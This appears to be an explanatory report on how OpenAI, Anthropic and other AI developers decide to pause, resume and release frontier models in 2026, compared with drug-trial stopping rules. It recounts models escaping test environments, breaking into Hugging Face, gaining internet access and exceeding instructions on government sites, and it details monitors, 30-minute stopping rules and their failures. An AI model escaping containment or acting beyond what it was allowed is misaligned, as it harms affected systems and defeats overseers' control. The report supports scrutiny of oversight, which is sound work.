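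In its posts of 7 August, 18 August and 1 September, OpenAI wrote that "we" had made these decisions, without naming the Safety Advisory Group, an executive or the board committee. Press reports on the September halts do not identify a decision-maker either. The halts therefore cannot settle the argument about how much power the Safety and Security Committee has. The committee is much stronger than its critics believe if it ordered them, but if management did, its ability to stop a training run remains untested.

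### The first training pause

In July 2026, OpenAI models being tested for hacking ability escaped their isolated environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

OpenAI had missed an earlier chance to stop. On 27 June its staff linked suspicious activity to the test but advised that stopping it "was not required". After a related problem on 4 July, the company fixed a server and resumed such tests three days later. Not For Private Gain, which cites these dates from OpenAI's disclosures, notes that nobody outside the company knows whether the Safety and Security Committee heard about the warnings. The decision to continue the test in June resembles the one in Rennes, where staff gave the other volunteers their next dose although they knew one was in hospital.

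After the incident, OpenAI stopped running its strongest models in research wherever they could execute code or use tools with access to the internet. It soon restored a more limited way to run code, then reviewed each remaining task before letting it resume. For two weeks, it also paused reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release. In this kind of training, a model attempts tasks, and whatever earned a high score is strengthened. The tasks can involve running programs or using other software, so a model can cause damage during training.

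OpenAI announced the two-week training pause on 18 August, in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). The two weeks were already over, but the company's largest planned reinforcement learning run remained on hold. OpenAI cited the July incident and the early evidence about Astra.

Altman gave a broader explanation, writing that OpenAI had always promised to act if its models' abilities were outpacing safety work, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). He also said that no single event had been decisive, according to 杨's *OpenAI持续暂停前沿模型训练*, an article on a Chinese financial news site. In the same comments, he said that abilities were improving faster than researchers had expected and that several observations showed some degree of misalignment, meaning that models were pursuing aims their developers did not intend. OpenAI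 did not include those observations in its post, so outsiders could not judge whether two weeks was too long or too short.

The same article reports that Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, admitted that the company had made a mistake in the July test by not using tools it already had for detecting what a model intended to do. It had not used them because it had underestimated the model. For models above a certain level of ability, OpenAI now requires monitoring in all reinforcement learning and testing that involves tools. It estimates that monitoring uses about 20% as much computing power as the activity being monitored, which gives a developer under commercial pressure a reason to limit it.

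### A rule for stopping within 30 minutes

The August post also introduced something close to a stopping rule. Automated monitors look for signs such as unauthorised access or data theft, and OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of detecting them. If a model has probably crossed an important security boundary, the alert goes to the safety, security and research teams. They are expected to pause the activity unless they can show within another 30 minutes that the alert is a false alarm. Fortune (2026) describes the pause as immediate once those 30 minutes have passed.

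The rule has two advantages over the longer chain of decision. The staff closest to the problem can pause training without waiting for the company's leaders, much as an investigator can stop dosing at a clinic. The rule also requires a reason to continue, because training pauses if staff cannot explain an alert within half an hour. In June, by contrast, a suspicious pattern led only to advice that stopping was unnecessary.

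But if staff used all the time allowed, a model could remain active for up to an hour after the monitors first detected a problem. That is fast for a safety review committee, but software can take thousands of actions in an hour. The rule also covers only what the monitors detect. The advisory group and the company's leaders still decide whether a model is safe enough to train further.

### The restrictions on Astra

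On 6 August OpenAI concluded that it could no longer rule out Critical hacking ability in Astra, a model it was still developing. It announced this the next day in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), citing its own tests and expert assessments. It paused all internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security controls and began monitoring Astra whenever it acted as an agent, carrying out tasks by itself.

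OpenAI acted on the possibility that Astra met the threshold, before establishing that it did. This is the more cautious approach, like a medical stopping rule that counts every reaction the drug might have caused. The company also tailored the restrictions to the danger by letting work continue in sufficiently secure environments, and it moved safety research there first. On 18 August, a significant number of tasks were still waiting.

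Whether this satisfied the *Preparedness Framework* depends on how one reads it. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that OpenAI would slow Astra's development until it had the right safeguards, as the framework required. Not For Private Gain reads the framework as a commitment to stop further development once a model is assessed as Critical. OpenAI had not assessed Astra as Critical as of 7 August, but it did so on 1 September, when it also said Astra's safeguards were good enough for release.

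The campaign's stronger objection concerns the missing safeguards. The framework did not specify what protections a Critical model would need, because OpenAI had intended to update it before any model reached that level. When Astra approached the threshold, the company had a criterion for acting but had to write the standard for restarting while its most valuable project was paused.

### The restart of 28 August

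OpenAI restarted its largest reinforcement learning run on 28 August, ten days after announcing that the run was on hold. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), published on 1 September, explains that the company first put new safety and security requirements in place. In the meantime it had carried out smaller training runs to study the models' behaviour and test the safeguards, much like trying a lower dose before a higher one. It continued to hold back some small experimental runs.

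The post describes the kinds of protection OpenAI added, such as isolating models from the internet and monitoring them more closely. It does not specify the results the run had to achieve before restarting, or who confirmed that it had achieved them. In a European drug trial, a restart needs approval from the authorities unless it meets conditions set in advance. OpenAI wrote its own conditions during the halt and judged for itself whether it had met them.

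The company published more evidence for releasing Astra than for restarting the large run. In tests that tempted models to attack surrounding systems instead of doing their assigned task, an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, tried to do so 56% of the time without its usual safeguards, while Astra never did. That is a large improvement, but as with a dose cohort that has no reactions, observing zero attempts doesn't show that the true rate is zero. Even 100 tests without an attempt would be compatible with a true rate of up to 3%.

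Astra also refused 91.5% of requests in a test of attempts to get around its hacking restrictions, compared with 59% for the earlier model. Because Astra does not refuse every such request, OpenAI added other safeguards, including monitors that can stop a task, and at first limited the model's most advanced hacking abilities to a small group of testers.

By 11 September OpenAI had launched the model as GPT-6 Astra. Siddiqui (2026) reports in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* that Altman was then discussing a voluntary pause coordinated with rival companies. A company that pauses alone may lose customers to competitors that carry on. A joint pause would reduce that risk for each company, but the rivals would have to agree to it.

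### The second pause

The August requirements did not prevent another escape. On 20 September, 23 days after the restart, an OpenAI research model exploited a configuration error and gained limited access to the internet from a restricted training environment.

The new monitoring raised an alert within minutes, and a member of staff soon acknowledged it. But TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reports that an automatic shutdown failed, and the model kept running for more than two hours before someone stopped it by hand. Under the August rule, staff should have paused the run within half an hour unless they could show that the alarm was false. The delay shows the risk of relying on a stop that nobody has tested under realistic conditions, or of treating an acknowledged alert as proof that someone has acted.

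OpenAI announced the second pause on Friday 25 September. *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026) notes that the announcement came hours after the company disclosed that its agents had exceeded their instructions on government websites, but OpenAI's incident report links the pause to the escape of 20 September. The pause covered training, testing and any use of the most capable models with tools, so it affected internal work as well as scaling.

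At first OpenAI said only that it would resume training when it was "confident" that it had additional safeguards. It later specified that it would first check its repairs and complete further tests in which it tried to defeat them. It would not continue training the model that had escaped, and planned instead to start a new run with improvements meant to make the model better behaved.

OpenAI resumed training on 1 October. To test its defences, it had teams of AI agents try to break out of their restricted environments. The agents found previously unknown flaws, which the company fixed, according to Reuters' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). OpenAI also barred internet access while training its most advanced models. KSL's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access* reports that the company also resumed internal use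 of those models.

These conditions were better than the ones in August because they included a test that the safeguards could fail. Finding new flaws was useful, but it was unclear how many remained. A stronger condition would have required another round of attacks that found nothing serious, with someone outside the project judging the result. Reuters does not report who approved the restart. OpenAI disclosed the restart on 23 October, three weeks after training had resumed, so no public announcement gave outsiders a chance to object beforehand.

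The length of the pause depends on which start date is used. Radar Digital's *OpenAI resumes AI training with internet blocked* (2026) gives 11 days, which implies that the pause began on the day of the escape. It lasted six days if counted from the announcement.

### The withholding of GPT-6.1 Astra

On 28 September, while training was still paused, OpenAI said it was delaying the release of GPT-6.1 Astra because its researchers had raised security concerns. Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar", according to NPR's *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns, as industry faces pressure* (2026). The model had become more persistent in completing tasks, and OpenAI had to weigh that ability against the risk of unauthorised behaviour.

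The delay was a release decision, the area where the Safety and Security Committee's authority is clearest. Jain explained the decision publicly, but that does not show whether she made it, the Safety Advisory Group recommended it or the committee required it. The delay suggests that researchers' objections can hold back a finished product, at least when public attention is intense. The White House had invited AI executives to a meeting the next day, and OpenAI was about to hold its annual developer conference.

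Jain's statement did not include test results or a threshold for the model to meet. "The bar" could be a fixed limit on unauthorised actions, or a judgement that the company can revise when it wants to release the model. A published limit would let outsiders check whether the model had improved or OpenAI had relaxed its standard.

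## Review bodies at Anthropic, Google DeepMind and other AI developers

Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, has published rules that identify who makes its scaling and release decisions. Two executives normally decide, and the board of directors and a separate trust learn of the decision afterwards. Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and xAI have published less detail.

### Who decides at Anthropic

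Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) is a voluntary policy on catastrophic risks, such as a model helping someone make a biological weapon. Version 3.4 took effect on 8 July 2026 and was still current on 2 December, when Anthropic (2026) last updated its policy page.

Every three to six months, Anthropic's staff write a Risk Report on the company's released models and some that it uses only internally. Chief executive Dario Amodei and the Responsible Scaling Officer, an employee in charge of carrying out the company's Responsible Scaling Policy, approve the report and decide whether development and release can go ahead. They then inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees elect a majority of the board.

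| Decision | Who makes it | Part played by the board and the trust |
|---|---|---|
| Approve a Risk Report and the plans based on it | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Both hear afterwards |
| Go ahead mainly because rivals' models are just as dangerous | The same two executives, with the board and the trust | Both must approve |
| Choose outside reviewers | Anthropic | It consults the board and needs the trust's approval |
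| Change the policy | The two executives propose, the board approves | The trust is consulted |

The second row concerns marginal risk, the danger that one company's model adds to that from other companies' models. Suppose four companies sell models that are equally useful for designing a weapon. If one company withdraws its model, a terrorist can still use the other three, so each model's marginal risk is close to zero although the total risk is high. All four companies can make this argument, and if they all act on it, none will withdraw its model.

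The board and the trust must approve a Risk Report when marginal risk plays a "major role" in the decision to proceed. If it plays a smaller part, Anthropic has to publish a comparison with its competitors, but the two executives still decide. The policy leaves questions of interpretation to the Responsible Scaling Officer, one of the two executives who would lose the final say. Anthropic could avoid this conflict by copying its own rule on redactions, under which a Risk Report counts as significantly redacted if any one of the officer, the chief executive, the board or the trust thinks it is.

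Anthropic publishes Risk Reports on a set schedule, whereas a safety review committee meets before each new dose. If Anthropic releases a much more capable model between reports, it must publish a separate analysis of that model. For a model used only inside the company, it has 30 days to publish after determining that the model poses significantly greater risks, so the model could be in use for weeks before outsiders learn of those risks. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) does include a section on the company's own review before internal use. It also includes Claude's review of the risk assessment, which provides little independence because Claude is Anthropic's own model.

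### The changes of 2026

Until February 2026, Anthropic described its policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis for the research organisation GovAI, Williams and Freund read this as implying a pause whenever the safeguards were not ready. The commitment always had an exception, which Anthropic broadened in the policy's second version so that it could relax its safeguards if a competitor was about to reach the same level of capability without equivalent ones.

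Anthropic dropped the commitment in Version 3.0. That version separated the measures Anthropic will take regardless of what its rivals do from recommendations for the whole industry, which Anthropic won't promise to follow alone. Protecting models from theft by a powerful state, for example, became a recommendation. Anthropic kept the safeguards it already had and began publishing Risk Reports. Anthropic (2026) lists the later changes in a public log.

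| Version | In force from | Main changes |
|---|---|---|
| 3.0 | 24 February | No unilateral commitment to pause; Risk Reports introduced |
| 3.1 | 2 April | Makes clear that Anthropic may pause even when the policy doesn't require it |
| 3.2 | 29 April | The trust can request outside review, must approve the reviewers and receives regular briefings |
| 3.3 | 26 May | New definition of the threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons |
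| 3.4 | 8 July | Unredacted reports go to at least 200 employees instead of all regular-clearance staff; public versions must disclose redactions |

Anthropic still promises to delay a highly capable model in two situations. If it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, it must wait until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model has contained the risk, it must wait until its own precautions match theirs. Both promises depend on knowing what rivals are developing in secret, and Anthropic concedes that it will often lack this information.

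Anthropic's main reason for the rewrite was competition. It argued that if it paused while less careful developers carried on, they would set the pace and Anthropic would lose its ability to do safety research on the most advanced models. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told Time that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", PC Gamer reported.

A second reason, according to Williams and Freund, is that Anthropic had an incentive not to declare that a model had reached a threshold, because under the old policy doing so could trigger expensive safeguards or a pause. Sponsors of drug trials have a similar incentive to write lenient stopping rules, but a regulator checks those rules before the trial starts, whereas nobody outside Anthropic had to approve its thresholds.

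The critics argue that Anthropic is now more likely to release a model whose risks it considers unacceptable. A pause would have been a credible warning to governments and rivals because it would have been costly. Williams and Freund doubt that a report admitting to high risk would cause the same alarm if Anthropic released the model anyway. They also worry that other developers will weaken their own commitments without adopting the new reports, and that Anthropic is "grading its own homework". Still, they came to see the rewrite more favourably, because they had never thought a pause likely and preferred an honest policy to a promise the company would break.

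One proposal is to require the board to sign off on any model above a certain level of capability. This seems a good idea, since it would take little effort and would involve the board before the decision is made.

### The trust and the founders' vote

The trust's power to request outside review is useful because its members may not be able to judge a technical argument themselves. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, considers the trust a good governance body but not an AI safety body. However, the reviews it requests can be private, so the public might never learn the results.

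Anthropic disclosed its share structure in its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which it filed on 26 October before selling shares to the public. According to Fortune's report on the filing, the trustees may not directly hold Anthropic stock. A single share, held through a company owned by the seven co-founders, carries 50.1% of the vote on almost everything except the trust's board seats. The founders lose this control once that company has had fewer than three of them for 90 days. The trust's powers have no end date, but they can be amended.

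This structure protects the trust from outside investors who might want faster releases. It gives much less protection from the founders, who, according to Mowshowitz, can overrule the trust together with the employees. Amodei, an executive whose decisions the trust reviews, is one of those founders, though he would need the support of other founders and employees to overrule it.

In other respects the trustees are more independent than the members of a typical data monitoring committee. Under the arrangement Anthropic announced in 2023, they choose their own successors, whereas a drug company appoints its committee. They can also comment publicly, and Anthropic's *Public Benefit Report* (2026) ends with a commentary by the trust.

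### Outside reviews so far

The policy automatically requires outside review only when a report is significantly redacted and covers a model above the threshold for automating AI research. Anthropic has also sought outside review of some reports that didn't meet that condition. In March 2026, METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, published a review of a report on whether Claude Opus 4.6 might sabotage the company's work. METR saw the unredacted version and thought the public one generally presented the evidence clearly.

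METR was more critical of the February Risk Report. In a review published in May, METR (2026) concluded that the section on automated research did not adequately support its claim that catastrophic risk was low. METR expected Anthropic to revise the public version.

In its August report, Anthropic disclosed that filters meant to block help with biological weapons had been off for 133 million exchanges with contractors over 11 months. It also downgraded a verdict from its February report. *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (Constantin, 2026) describes both admissions. The company deserves credit for publishing this, but the case also shows a weakness of self-reporting. The executives who approve a report depend on records of which safeguards are working, much as a safety review committee depends on complete listings of adverse events.

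In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, published on 5 November 2026, METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low. METR thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the threshold for automated research, but most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking they had not.

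The review came 113 days after the date it assessed, and Anthropic released a newer model within a week. A dose-escalation committee with the same delay would not review a cohort until the next one had received its dose.

Anthropic could also redact what METR published. METR disclosed in a companion study, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), that Anthropic had removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it did so because the information could help other developers move faster. METR could still share its main conclusions about risk, but readers cannot check most of the evidence and have to trust METR's judgement.

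Anthropic had begun to widen METR's access three weeks before these two assessments appeared. It announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026) that a METR team had begun to receive access similar to an employee's. Anthropic's criteria for evaluators include expertise and holding no equity in the company they evaluate. These measures give outsiders better information but no vote on the decision.

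### A threshold that Anthropic has met

One way to meet the automated-research threshold is for AI to improve at twice its normal rate, plausibly because AI is doing much of the research. In an example from Anthropic's policy, more computing power and better methods together normally make training nine times as effective in a year. At double the rate, one year would bring two years' normal progress, making training 81 times (9 × 9) as effective.

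In August, Anthropic estimated that the acceleration was less than twofold. METR calculated from the private report that the figure was 1.97. This is so close to the threshold that a small change of method could decide whether Anthropic had crossed it. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) reports that METR found development to be around twice as fast as a year earlier. This alone does not meet the threshold, since some of the increase could come from more staff or computing power.

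On 10 November, Anthropic amended its prospectus to disclose that it had determined it had met the threshold. It based this on the models it expected to build and its overall rate of progress, not on its observations of current models. A day earlier, in its safety document for Claude Mythos 5.2, the company had judged, with some uncertainty, that this model did not meet the threshold. Zinner (2026) quotes the filing in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* and reports finding no separate announcement in Anthropic's newsroom or on its policy page.

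Acting on a forecast is sensible, because by the time test results show faster progress, the research behind it has already happened. But the consequences of the determination are unclear. The requirement for outside review and the promises to delay depend on having, or being about to have, a model that crosses the threshold. Anthropic said it was still evaluating the implications, whereas a good trial protocol specifies in advance what will stop if a stopping criterion is met.

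### Pauses without a commitment

Anthropic has paused work since dropping its commitment. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (1 September 2026) reported that the company had paused some training and reassigned teams after incidents in which Claude was running without its usual hacking safeguards as part of a test. Each reassigned team had to meet security criteria before returning to its earlier work. Such criteria are a better basis for restarting than an executive's general confidence, although Anthropic set them for itself.

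Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who co-founded an AI standards nonprofit, welcomed such slowdowns as a first step. He told Fortune that the industry needed "predictable, verifiable pacing" instead of ad hoc decisions, and that serious preventive controls still seemed to be missing.

On 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up with development (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). The pause applied to releases and did not by itself stop the company from training more capable models.

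In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, the essay containing the announcement, Amodei (2026) still calls a halt to AI development infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. He writes that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe AI could not be built safely. He also proposes legislation that includes testing, embedded outside evaluators and speed limits on AI that improves itself. This partly answers a criticism by Williams and Freund, who argued that a company blaming competition for its weaker promises should push harder for rules that bind its competitors. Until such rules exist, Anthropic can end its voluntary pauses at its own discretion.

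### Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and xAI

The safety frameworks that these four companies published in 2025 leave approval with management, where they make clear who approves at all.

| Company | Who approves | What the framework covers |
|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind | An internal governance body | Release, and large-scale internal use of models that could greatly speed up AI research |
| Meta | Senior leaders | Release and, for the most dangerous models, development |
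| Microsoft | Executive officers or their delegates | Release, with a pause in development if a risk cannot be controlled |
| xAI | Not clearly stated | Mainly models in use |

Google DeepMind's September 2025 framework requires the "appropriate corporate governance function" to accept the safety argument before the company releases a model that has reached a dangerous level of capability. An earlier version gave examples of such bodies, including the company's AGI Safety Council. It is unclear from the wording whether the people judging a model also helped to build it.

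Meta's framework, like OpenAI's, has two thresholds. Meta commits to not releasing a model at the lower one and to stopping development at the higher one. The second commitment covers training more clearly than Google DeepMind's approval rule, but Meta's own leaders still judge whether a model has reached either threshold.

At Microsoft, executive officers receive the test results and a recommendation, and they or their delegates decide whether to release the model. The company's framework is subject to internal audit and board oversight, which could expose a bad decision later, but it does not require the board to approve a model before release.

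xAI, which Elon Musk founded, planned to assign "risk owners" to particular dangers. Its record shows why a published framework may not restrain a developer. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, report that xAI released its model Grok 4 without the accompanying safety document, despite committing to share evaluation results. The company's draft framework had also contained specific thresholds, which Grok 4 exceeded in tests of hacking ability. The final version, published a month after the model's release, left them out.

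None of the four frameworks gives a person or body outside management a clear right to block a model. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR examine their most capable internal models in early 2026, according to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. This was a pilot assessment, so METR could report a danger but had no power to stop a model.

### A study of twelve frameworks

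In December 2025, Stelling and colleagues, then all at the nonprofit SaferAI, scored the frameworks of twelve developers against 65 criteria based on risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. A framework scored 0% on a criterion it did not mention and 100% on one it met to the highest standard. A vague phrase such as "may consider" earned less than a firm promise. One researcher scored the governance criteria and another scored those in the other three areas, then two more checked all 780 scores for consistency.

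| Developer | Overall score | Governance score |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | 49% |
| OpenAI | 33% | 35% |
| G42 | 24% | 38% |
| Meta | 21% | 15% |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | 12% |
| Microsoft | 18% | 25% |
| xAI | 16% | 16% |
| Median of all twelve | 18% | 20% |

According to their frameworks, only three of the twelve developers had a board-level risk committee. Seven scored zero on internal audit, and only Anthropic described an executive risk officer in detail. Most frameworks left it unclear who made the final decision or held a veto, and used discretionary wording for important steps such as pausing development.

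Governance also had the most room for improvement. A developer that adopted the best practice found at any of the twelve for each criterion would score 75% on governance, compared with the median of 20%. Since at least one developer has already adopted each of these practices on paper, the others cannot easily argue that they are impractical.

The scores measure what companies have written down, so a developer with a strong but undocumented committee would score badly, while one that ignored its own framework could score well. The method also rewards having a threshold, even one too high to catch a dangerous model. Small differences between companies mean little. Meta finished one point ahead of Google DeepMind, but another rating, which looked at more than the frameworks, gave Google DeepMind 20% and Meta 5%.

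Stelling and colleagues disclose that SaferAI helped write the framework of G42, an Emirati company that came third in their study. The highest score went to version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, which still contained the commitment to pause.

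## Outside review of AI scaling decisions, compared with medical practice

OpenAI and Anthropic have both halted work voluntarily, and each decided for itself when to resume. Researchers have proposed boards that could refuse permission instead. In November 2026 OpenAI agreed to let four outside organisations examine its models and records from inside the company, but none is known to have the right to stop a training run.

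### Boards with the power to refuse

A company can use a model for months without releasing it, for example to write code or run experiments. Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025), in *AI Behind Closed Doors*, call this internal deployment. They expect the most capable models to appear inside companies first and perhaps never reach customers, because a company can get further ahead of its rivals by keeping an automated AI researcher to itself.

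Under one proposal, each developer would set up an Internal Deployment Overseeing Board and an Internal Deployment Team to supervise decisions about internal use and enforce the company's safety policies. Before a model was used inside the company, staff would test it for scheming, which means secretly pursuing aims its developers did not intend. The board would thus act early, as a safety review committee does before a dose is raised. But a company that creates a board voluntarily can usually weaken or abolish it.

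A board created by law would be harder to remove. In *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, Hastings-Woodhouse (2025) imagines that the US government has taken over the development of the most advanced AI. Congress would give a board of technical experts the authority to approve or reject key decisions, particularly on training new models or giving existing ones more permissions. At formal checkpoints, the project would have to present a safety case, which is a structured, evidence-based argument that the next stage is safe enough. Technical staff as well as leaders could call an emergency pause.

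The board would receive reports at regular intervals, whenever the computing power behind a model grew by a set amount, and whenever a model showed an ability on a prepared list. Hastings-Woodhouse would set the thresholds for reporting well below those for a pause, to give the board some warning. For emergencies, she suggests a channel like CRITIC, an American system for urgent intelligence. In its first year, CRITIC cut the time urgent reports took to reach the White House from nine and a half hours to less than one. A fast channel would help, since OpenAI's independent directors learned of Microsoft's unapproved test in India only because an employee mentioned it.

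The FDA can refuse to let drug companies start trials, yet the companies remain private. This suggests that a binding board for AI would not require a government takeover.

Such a board would also need a voting rule. Suppose it has seven members, each with a 30% chance of overlooking a real danger and voting to proceed. If four votes are enough, the board wrongly proceeds 13% of the time. If it needs five, the figure falls to 3%. The stricter rule also blocks more safe steps, 2.6% instead of 0.3% if each member has a 10% chance of voting against a safe step. The stricter rule still seems better when a wrong approval would do much more harm than a delay. Its benefit would be smaller if the members tended to make the same mistakes.

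### Safety cases and shared thresholds

OpenAI has endorsed part of this idea. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (28 September 2026), it says developers should have to produce structured safety documents before they continue reinforcement learning on any of their most advanced models. Ideally these documents would amount to safety cases, but OpenAI calls that "an aspirational north star". It doubts that safety cases for AI can yet be as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of ability brings new complexity.

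Under such a rule, training would stop if the document were missing, just as EMA requires a written conclusion before the next dose. But if the team that wants to continue also decides whether its own safety case is good enough, the requirement may add little except a record for later investigators.

OpenAI has also called for standards that apply to its competitors. In *Building standards for the next phase of AI*, dated 21 September, it asked for common measurements and incident reporting. Two months later, in *People must remain in control of the future*, it argued for limits on how capable AI becomes relative to people. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that developers would have to put safeguards in place before each increase in capability.

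To measure the steps, OpenAI proposes using perplexity alongside other tests. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. If the model gave probability pᵢ to the word that actually came next at position i, then over N words:

perplexity = exp(−(1/N) Σ ln pᵢ)

A model that gives every correct word a probability of 25% has a perplexity of 4, as if it were choosing among four equally likely words. At 50% the perplexity is 2, so lower perplexity means better prediction. Reinforcement learning can make a model much better at hacking without making it better at predicting text, and perplexity would miss that improvement. OpenAI's pauses in 2026 mainly concerned reinforcement learning, so the other tests would matter a great deal.

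OpenAI wants the first check in its proposal to concern how well people can monitor a model, but has not specified what evidence would pass, according to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), an AI-assisted news analysis. In *People must remain in control of the future*, Downes (2026) dismisses the plan as a fancy way of saying there are no limits. His criticism is too harsh if developers agree on fixed numerical limits before their models reach them, but he is right if they set each limit only when a model approaches it. OpenAI had much the same problem with Astra, when it lacked a standard for safeguards at its Critical threshold.

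Shared thresholds would still reduce the competitive pressure against pausing. A sponsor that pauses a trial knows that its rivals answer to the same regulator, but an AI developer that pauses alone has no assurance that others will do the same.

### Outside assessors inside OpenAI

Outside testers used to examine a model mostly in its final form, shortly before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such tests could not have caught the July attack on Hugging Face, which arose much earlier in development. Testing the model alone also cannot reveal risks that depend on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitors cover every use of a model.

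After Anthropic promised to admit outside evaluators, Altman pledged on 12 September that OpenAI would give them "employee-like access" too. On 16 November OpenAI announced its first agreements, with four organisations.

| Assessor | What it examines | Conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models covertly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would notice | Six people for four months |
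| Goodfire | What happens inside a model during training | Works mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, but also publishes findings |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far | Sets its own priorities within that run |
| Transluce | Whether OpenAI's own tests detect deception and manipulation | Six weeks from early December, without payment |

*OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes OpenAI's description of METR's access, which can include source code, training data, monitoring systems and versions of a model saved during training. METR can look for failures that OpenAI's own tests missed. It sees much more than the public does, and its access covers training as well as release.

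The assessors' access also falls short of what Altman promised. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* states that its access is not comparable to an employee's. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four assessors seem able to talk to staff and that none can read the company's internal messages. Apollo's assessors must involve OpenAI before a substantive conversation with an employee who is not on an approved list. Assessors can ask to speak to people who are not on the list. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) also reports OpenAI's reply that no standards for such assessments exist yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships.

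These limits matter because records contain only what somebody thought worth recording. MHRA inspectors found that some drug-trial committees had listings that omitted adverse events recorded in the clinic's notes. An AI assessor who can't ask an engineer what is missing may also have incomplete records without knowing it.

### Conflicts, disputes and publication

OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* includes protocols on conflicts of interest and cooling-off periods, which usually require people to wait before moving between a reviewer and the company it reviews. The field needs these periods because it is small. For example, Mikita Balesni was a founding member of Apollo, helped write *AI Behind Closed Doors* and then worked at OpenAI, which Apollo now assesses.

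According to Mowshowitz, The Information reported that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined. The refusal suggests that Goodfire values its independence, but a drug trial's monitoring committee would be unlikely to accept a member whom the sponsor had recently tried to hire. Mowshowitz thinks Goodfire's role looks much like contract work, which is useful to OpenAI but is not outside review.

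Transluce can take a disagreement to OpenAI's executives and then to the Safety and Security Committee of the nonprofit's board, or go directly to the committee. The committee, which seems to have had no source of information other than management, will also receive the unredacted report. But this process stays within OpenAI, whereas the two committees in ACUMEN, the melatonin trial, must seek the regulator's advice if they cannot agree.

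OpenAI's publication terms for external testers seem to have improved within a year. *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (OpenAI, 2025) describes a system in which testers needed the company's written approval before publishing. In one sample contract, the terms themselves were confidential. OpenAI never made payment depend on the results, but testers had little room to complain publicly about their conditions.

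The new assessors can describe those conditions. Transluce will report which requests for access OpenAI refused and how the refusals affected its conclusions. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence behind Apollo's findings, but it cannot ask for removals simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes the right to explain such limits as essential.

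Some restrictions on what Apollo can publish remain severe. If an engineer told Apollo that a monitor had been off all weekend, Apollo could publish this only if OpenAI formally confirmed it or Apollo independently established it. If OpenAI refused to confirm it, Apollo could report the refusal. OpenAI also wants time to fix problems before publication (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*). A delay is sensible for a security flaw that hackers could exploit, but less so for a finding that managers ignored a warning.

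Even a well-informed report may change nothing. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that embedded evaluations "may not amount to much" if their findings carry little weight in development decisions. The terms Transluce lists include no right to delay training or release and no deadline for OpenAI to respond to findings.

### The dismissal of three researchers

Outside assessors rely on people inside the company. In October 2026, OpenAI dismissed safety researchers Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. Korbak had been METR's technical contact for the investigation of the Hugging Face attack.

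OpenAI called the matter a "breach of trust". It said an investigation had found that the three researchers broke its policies on handling sensitive information, and it said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", according to the Associated Press in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026).

Korbak, Wang and Balesni give a different account in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, a letter to the company's oversight bodies. They write that OpenAI was still developing its policies during the investigation, and that Korbak tried to follow them as they stood. Balesni was working with other companies on commitments to keep models monitorable. He says senior people knew of and supported this work, and that he removed sensitive details before sharing documents. Wang had permission to use an executive's email for recruiting and had asked the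 company to end that access when she no longer needed it. She says she later opened a sensitive message by accident and reported it within minutes. All three deny leaking information to the press.

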